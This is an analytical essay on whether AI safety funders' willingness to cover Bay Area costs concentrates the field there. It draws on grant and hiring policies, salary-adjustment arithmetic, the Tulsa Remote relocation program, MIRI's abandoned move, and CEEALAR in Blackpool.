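Funders cover Bay Area costs mostly by accepting the budgets applicants propose. Coefficient Giving invites founders of new AI safety organizations to request from $200,000 to more than $200 million, and wants their budgets to include competitive salaries. It can usually support work outside the United States, though foreign grantees may wait longer for the money. Applicants for its career-transition grants can live in any country and also propose their own budgets. Neither program has a formula that adjusts grants for location, so an applicant in San Francisco can request more for rent than one in Pittsburgh.

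The Long-Term Future Fund adjusted its grants more openly before it closed. Its managers considered what applicants could earn in industry, how expensive their city was, and whether they had a family.

Some funders are looking for work outside the Bay Area. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance was open to applicants from anywhere in the world. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (lukeprog, 2025) lists policy work in neglected countries among the gaps Coefficient Giving wants to fill. The post attributes these gaps mainly to a lack of promising applications, which suggests that a lack of money isn't what keeps such projects from starting.

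Nobody seems to have published AI safety grants broken down by location. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, but their headline figures don't show where the grantees lived. A count based on the individual write-ups would leave out the 52 grantees who asked the fund not to publish theirs. Without this data, outsiders can't tell whether Bay Area applicants get larger or more frequent grants than similar people elsewhere. Funders could easily check this from their own records.

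Coefficient Giving profiles four past recipients of its career grants, two of whom used the money to study in Britain, one in London and one in Cambridge. These examples are hand-picked, but they show that some of the money goes outside California.

Much of what funders pay in the Bay Area also has little to do with location. Living costs explain little of METR's high pay, and a nonprofit competing with a frontier lab's offer might have to pay most of the salary premium even in Pittsburgh. The argument about concentration therefore applies mainly to junior staff and fellows, who receive a small share of the money.

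### Where funders want their own staff

Coefficient Giving favors the Bay Area more clearly in its hiring than in its grants. Its listing for a *Senior Advisor, GCR Partnerships*, which closed in April 2026, offered $319,500 to someone who would advise major donors on global catastrophic risks, with lower pay for people outside the Bay Area. Coefficient Giving strongly preferred someone who lived there, and it offered to help with moving costs.

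In late 2025, Coefficient Giving advertised for a grantmaker to work on the safety policies of AI companies, with the same preference and the same help. It would consider exceptional people elsewhere if they traveled to the Bay Area about once a month. Twelve trips at $2,000 each would cost $24,000 a year. If pay outside the Bay Area were 10% lower, as in its listing for researchers, Coefficient Giving would save about $25,500 on the job's top Program Officer salary of about $255,000. After travel costs, hiring remotely at that salary would save only about $1,500 a year.

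A job-board copy of Coefficient Giving's *Partnerships Associate* listing requires two days a week in the San Francisco office. Someone who can't move may not get the job, so this requirement pulls people to the Bay Area more directly than a grant that covers rent.

Coefficient Giving's reasons for wanting staff in the Bay Area have more to do with donors and labs than with rent. The senior advisor will spend much of their time meeting wealthy people there, many with technical backgrounds in AI. The partnerships team helped direct more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, and its catastrophic-risk staff work with more than two dozen donors. The grantmaker needs good relationships with people at frontier labs. Coefficient Giving staff also teach grantmaking to MATS fellows in the Bay Area, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

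Other charities are following the same donors. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give more to effective charities, wants someone in the Bay Area to look after its supporters. Its *Hiring Head of Community Engagement, US* reports that Californians gave over $14 million in 2025, of which $11.5 million came from 50 people, an average of about $230,000 each. Giving What We Can probably chose the job's location because of these donors.

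A strong preference for the Bay Area could do harm when good grantmakers are scarce. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that when a strong candidate turns Coefficient Giving down, it often ends up with one fewer grantmaker, and millions of dollars are delayed by another year. Losing even a few people who won't leave London or Boston could therefore outweigh the cost of the trips they would have needed.

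### How location-adjusted pay changes who moves

Location-adjusted pay means paying more for the same job in an expensive city. Employers often add a percentage to the salary, which can reward senior people for moving while leaving junior people worse off.

Suppose an employer pays 25% more in the Bay Area, where housing costs an extra $18,000 a year. Someone on $80,000 gets a $20,000 raise. Taxes in California take about 40% of it, leaving about $12,000, so the employee loses about $6,000 a year by moving. Someone on $300,000 gets a $75,000 raise, keeps about $39,000 after tax of about 48%, and comes out about $21,000 ahead.

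The next table uses those higher tax rates to compare four ways of paying the same two people. The flat allowance is $30,000, enough to cover the junior employee's extra housing cost after tax. The last row assumes the junior employee runs the office and has to be there, while the senior researcher could work anywhere.

| Pay rule | Junior employee's gain from moving | Senior researcher's gain from moving | Extra salary cost for both |
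|---|---|---|---|
| 25% more in the Bay Area | −$6,000 | $21,000 | $95,000 |
| Flat allowance in the Bay Area | $0 | −$2,400 | $60,000 |
| Equal pay everywhere | −$18,000 | −$18,000 | $0 |
| Allowance only for required office work | $0 | −$18,000 | $30,000 |

The percentage rule costs the most. If the aim is to help people afford rent, it favors the wrong people, because those with higher salaries get larger adjustments. It also discourages newcomers, who probably gain the most from being near others in the field. A participant in the July 2026 debate about expensive cities made the same point and added that many organizations don't explain how they make the adjustment.

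A flat allowance covers rent without giving anyone much of a financial reason to move. Equal pay across cities rewards people for living somewhere cheap, but the right amount is hard to set. A salary that is adequate in San Francisco is generous in Pittsburgh, and one based on Pittsburgh's costs would make it hard to hire junior employees in San Francisco.

Paying only for required office work is the cheapest way to get people into the office when they need to be there. One participant in the debate had done this at a financial technology startup, and argued that employers who think people work better together should pay extra for it. But it can be hard to decide which jobs require the office, and a manager who likes having people around may decide that they all do.

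Coefficient Giving's adjustment for researchers is mild by comparison. On a $416,000 salary, the 10% difference is worth about $21,000 after tax, so a senior researcher with $18,000 of extra housing costs would gain $3,000 by moving to San Francisco. If the same 10% applied to its lowest salary of $151,800, it would be worth about $9,000 after tax, half the extra housing cost. Senior staff therefore have little financial reason to choose San Francisco, and junior staff would be better off living elsewhere.

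### Paying people to move to Tulsa

The best evidence that payments can get people to relocate comes from Tulsa Remote, which gives remote workers $10,000 to move to Tulsa, Oklahoma, and stay for at least a year. By 2024 it had attracted 3,475 workers. According to Nemecek, 96% had completed the year and 70% still lived in Tulsa.

Many people who accepted Tulsa Remote's offer might have moved to Tulsa anyway. *The Effects of Tulsa Remote on Inducing Moves to Tulsa* (Bartik, 2025) estimates that 58–70% would not have moved without it. The study compared where accepted and rejected applicants later lived. Because both groups had applied, the comparison largely accounts for existing interest in living in Tulsa, but it may not fully account for differences between the people the program chose and those it rejected. Tulsa Remote sponsored the study.

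The program spends about $15,000 per participant, including administration and services. If 58–70% of participants moved because of the offer, each move it caused cost about $21,000–26,000. This is cheap compared with persuading employers to move. Upjohn Institute's *Each dollar spent drawing remote workers to Tulsa delivers $4 benefit* estimates that a business tax incentive costing the same per job would sway only about 6% of businesses.

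Yoo (2024), in *The Welfare Consequences of Incoming Remote Workers on Local Residents*, compared downtown Tulsa, where most of the first participants settled, with similar areas outside the city. After a year, the program had increased the downtown population by 2.87%, an increase roughly equal to the number of people it had brought in. This makes it less likely that nearly all of them would have come anyway.

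Tulsa Remote shows that an employer or funder could attract some people by paying for a move, but the result only partly applies to the Bay Area. Participants saved an average of $25,000 a year on housing compared with workers who didn't move, according to Fortune (2024), so the $10,000 grant was less than a third of their first-year financial gain. Someone moving to the Bay Area faces higher housing costs. After 40% tax, a $10,000 relocation payment would cover an extra $1,500 a month in housing costs for only four months.

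Tulsa's participants had also applied to move and could keep their jobs if they moved, so they were probably much easier to persuade than a settled researcher.

Bartik concludes that the program's support services and related policies, such as those on housing, matter at least as much as the cash and the selection of participants. *Location-Specificity and Relocation Incentive Programs for Remote Workers* finds that taking part in the local community was an important reason people wanted to stay. This fits the idea that safety researchers stay in Berkeley mainly for the people they know there.

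A safety funder could use the same method to spread people out. At Tulsa's cost per move, $1 million would pay for about 67 moves out of the Bay Area, of which 39–47 might not have happened otherwise. Researchers would probably be harder to move than Tulsa's remote workers because more of them would have to leave close colleagues behind.

### Why people came to the Bay Area

The frontier labs did not start the hub. MIRI moved to the area in 2005, ten years before OpenAI existed, partly to be near its donors. The donors mattered because of where they lived, not because they offered to cover higher rents. MIRI (2013) gave other reasons for taking a larger office in downtown Berkeley. The office was half a block from a train station and two blocks from the University of California campus, which MIRI described as first in the world for mathematical logic. MIRI also shared the floor with the Center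 for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that taught reasoning skills.

The labs better explain the hub's recent growth. London, the other large center for technical safety work, is home to Google DeepMind. Work on American policy is concentrated in Washington and much of the work on biosecurity is around Boston, even though some of the same funders pay for it. If funders' willingness to cover high costs drew people to the Bay Area, more policy and biosecurity organizations should have gone there too.

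Some people would not have come without the money. A fellow with no savings can't spend 12 weeks in Berkeley unless somebody pays for housing. But fellows usually choose a program for its mentors and its record of getting people jobs, so free housing in Blackpool wouldn't be a close substitute. Funders' payments probably enable most people to follow colleagues and labs to the Bay Area, rather than giving them the reason to go.

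### What each arrival adds

The best account of how people in the hub help one another comes from the rationalist community, which overlaps heavily with AI safety in Berkeley. *Location Discussion Takeaways* (mingyuan, 2020), written by a MIRI employee in a personal capacity, estimates that at least 400 members lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic. People had tried several times to map all the friendships and working relationships among them, and each time everyone was connected, directly or through others.

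Concentration makes it easier to change jobs. mingyuan and Oliver Habryka had each worked at four organizations in the rationalist and effective altruism movements without leaving the area. Habryka also thought he very likely would not have started the new version of LessWrong without knowing another member, Vaniver, socially. Both had come to Berkeley because MIRI and CFAR were there.

But the LessWrong example is not clear-cut. Vaniver replied that the groundwork for reviving the site began in Austin, with flights to occasional reunions. Vaniver said living in the same city later made meetings much easier, but wasn't sure video calls would have failed.

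CFAR's own research is also hard to interpret. Ruby cites its 2017 finding that moving to the Bay Area because of CFAR was one of the strongest predictors of a rise in participants' expected impact. But people who were already planning more ambitious work had more reason to move, so their expected impact might have risen just as much elsewhere.

Each newcomer probably makes a large hub only slightly more useful. Moretti's study of inventors found that doubling a cluster's size raises output per person by about 5%. At that rate, adding 20 people to a hub of 400 would make everyone there about 0.3% more productive. Few people would move to Berkeley for an extra 0.3%, so the feedback in the argument's third step looks weak in a hub this large.

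Losses in other cities also partly offset the hub's gain. On the same estimate, one newcomer adds the equivalent of about 7% of one researcher's output across the 400 people in the hub. If the newcomer left a group of 20 in Boston, each person there would become about 0.35% less productive, a total loss of about the same size. The newcomer may do better work in Berkeley, but the people around them in the two cities combined gain almost nothing. A funder who counts only the benefit to Berkeley will overestimate the value of the move.

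Vaniver said that having everyone in one place helps people get work done, but a healthy group near every major university and technology center would help with recruiting. The groups in Boston and Seattle might have been stronger if so many of their members hadn't left for the Bay Area.

### MIRI's search for a home elsewhere

MIRI tried harder than any other safety organization to leave the Bay Area. In late 2020 it was considering the Toronto area and rural New Hampshire. In the 2021 post *MIRI location optimization and related topics discussion*, MIRI's communications lead announced that the organization would move "with high probability". Its top choices were Bellingham, Washington, a city of about 90,000 near the Canadian border, and Peekskill, a small town about an hour by train from New York City.

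MIRI mainly wanted a place where researchers could think unusually clearly, not to save money. Ideally, this would be a quiet campus near nature with room to build, low crime, permissive zoning and a walkable town nearby. Few properties met all of these conditions, and a search around Madison, Wisconsin, found no usable ones. After hundreds of hours, MIRI had a list of 30 promising areas. It thought it was equally likely to buy a campus near somewhere like Bellingham or Peekskill or to take an ordinary office in a city such as Reno.

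MIRI did neither. It had become less certain about its research strategy and didn't want to make an expensive move based on a guess about its needs two to five years later. It also planned to let more staff work away from Berkeley. The objections to its favorite places had also grown stronger. Someone who had lived north of New York City warned that an hour's train ride to Grand Central usually meant a journey of at least an hour and a half. Others worried about Bellingham's dark winters, and one person gave a 40% chance of leaving within two years if the group moved near Seattle.

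MIRI says it stayed in the Bay Area mainly for strategic reasons, although people sometimes say it stayed because the community there was too important to leave. Others did worry about leaving the community. mingyuan and several housemates went through all the rationalists they knew and could think of only five who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire. An Open Philanthropy employee, speaking personally, thought that Bellingham and Peekskill were too far from major cities to attract good people, especially those whose partners also needed jobs.

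MIRI's decision not to move is evidence against the idea that funders' payments hold organizations in place. MIRI seriously considered leaving, and homes in Bellingham cost only about 40% as much per square foot as in Berkeley, but the cost of moving and uncertainty about the future were enough to stop it. This is only one case, however, and MIRI made the decision during a pandemic, before the recent rise in San Francisco's rents.

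### Why nobody wants to move first

A hub can survive even if most of its members would rather be elsewhere, because nobody has a reason to move first. For example, a junior researcher whose 10% productivity gain in Berkeley is worth $166,000 a year would save only $36,000 by moving to Pittsburgh alone. If all the researcher's colleagues moved too, they could keep most of that gain and save $36,000 each.

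In 2022, one effective altruist proposed moving the center of the American movement to the East Coast, between Boston and Washington. They listed ten highly ranked universities there and two in the Bay Area. They also pointed out that many people working on biosecurity, policy and animal welfare were already in the East, and that flights to London take about eight hours from New York and eleven from San Francisco. They expected people to spend less on travel and, in Boston or Washington, less on living costs.

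The proposal is weaker for AI safety than for other causes, and its author accepted that the Bay Area might be the best place for existing AI safety groups. Critics said that Boston, New York and Washington are too far apart for weekly meetings, so counting them as a single hub is misleading. Another critic objected to the financial argument, saying that a group that mainly wanted to save money should leave big cities altogether.

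The most serious objection was that anyone starting a new project in the East would be far from most other organizations and funders. A joint move by a few leading organizations could solve this coordination problem, but one critic estimated that it would take each of them weeks or months of staff time.

Some rationalists had already suggested a way around the problem: each person would promise to move only if enough others did the same, perhaps 50 in all. The Free State Project used this method to collect 20,000 pledges from libertarians to move to New Hampshire. This method would be harder for safety researchers, because their employers would have to move too and the frontier labs would stay in San Francisco.

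A large funder is in a better position to lead a move away from the Bay Area. Coefficient Giving provided roughly 70% of the field's money in 2025, and lukeprog describes how it finds founders and helps shape their organizations. It could ask several founders to start in the same cheaper city at the same time, with an office and a shared events budget. Keeping its own staff near the Bay Area's labs and donors gives grantees another reason to stay, and probably does more to sustain the hub than paying a junior employee's extra rent.

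### A cheaper site in Blackpool

The best-known cheaper alternative is the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR), formerly the EA Hotel, in the English seaside town of Blackpool. Since 2018 it has given people a place to live and work while they study, change careers or start projects. It hosts about 20 people at a time and supported 66 between January and late November 2025.

CEEALAR says it costs about half as much as London or San Francisco, and its budget roughly supports this. It gives two slightly inconsistent sets of figures for 2026, a full budget of £270,000 and a £330,000 funding gap that is about 90% of the budget. These imply a cost of roughly $1,500–2,000 a month per resident, compared with about $3,000 for a room in Berkeley, a desk at Mox and two catered meals per working day.

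In November 2025, CEEALAR had money for about four more months and urgently needed £30,000 to repair its roof. A commenter pointed out that MATS had recently received a grant of more than $30 million. The gap is weak evidence that funders prefer expensive places, because MATS also offers well-known mentors and has a much higher bar for entry. CEEALAR deliberately takes people who don't yet have the credentials that funders look for, so it would have trouble raising money even in Berkeley.

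Its evidence of success is also weak. Residents reported that they were 106% more productive than they would have been elsewhere, and 89% rated CEEALAR as more impactful than a major effective altruism conference, but they had received cheap housing and so had a reason to be generous. A better sign is that the organizers of a British AI safety bootcamp met there, and one of them later co-founded ML4Good, which had funding to run 18 bootcamps.

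CEEALAR planned a three-month AI safety fellowship for 10–15 people in 2026, and someone from MATS offered to share resources for a similar program in Blackpool. If MATS placed some of its regular fellows in Blackpool with the same mentors, it could compare their later work with that of fellows in Berkeley to help test whether location or mentoring matters more.

Funders also support programs in London, which spreads the field out but doesn't make it much cheaper, because London costs about as much as Berkeley.

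### Whether safety money raises local rents

Safety nonprofits are too small to have caused much of the rise in Bay Area rents. They probably employ no more than about 350 people in the area, while OpenAI had about 4,000 employees worldwide at the end of 2025 and Anthropic now has about 5,300. The labs don't seem to publish how many people they hire in the Bay Area. Even if safety nonprofits had added 150 jobs there in the year to spring 2026, that would have been at most 1.5% of the 10,000–15,000 jobs the metropolitan area gained.

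The difference in spending power is larger still. If 350 nonprofit employees earned an average of $250,000, their pay would total about $88 million a year. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its staff in a single quarter. Even if only half of that went to people in the Bay Area, Anthropic would at that rate spend nearly 40 times as much on staff there in a year as the nonprofits would.

Tulsa is an example of how many newcomers it can take to affect a housing market. The Tulsa Remote program raised the downtown population by nearly 3%. Yoo estimated that local residents gained slightly on average, but that rents rose and some low-paid and non-working renters were worse off. The Upjohn Institute warns that the effects could be quite different where housing is hard to build, as it is in San Francisco.

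By comparison, 350 people are about 0.04% of the combined population of San Francisco and Berkeley. Even if every 1% increase in population raised rents by 3%, those 350 people would add only about $5 a month to the advertised rent of a one-bedroom in San Francisco.

Rents rose 11–26% in a year in San Francisco, where the labs are, and 3–5% in Berkeley, where most of the safety nonprofits are. This also suggests that the labs are driving the increases. Wealth probably affects rents more than the number of new jobs does. KQED's *Even Some Tech Workers Can't Afford to Stay* reports that the head of Joint Venture Silicon Valley, a regional research group, told its annual conference that the area's hot economy was creating a lot of wealth but not as many jobs.

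AI safety funding could still have a small effect on the rental market near the offices in Berkeley. If 100 fellows arrived at once and shared new rentals in groups of four, they would need 25 homes. Landlords registered 316 new tenancies in the city in the last three months of 2025, so the fellows would take about 8% of the new tenancies in a similar quarter. A program could reduce this effect by using student housing over the summer or by renting the same homes all year.
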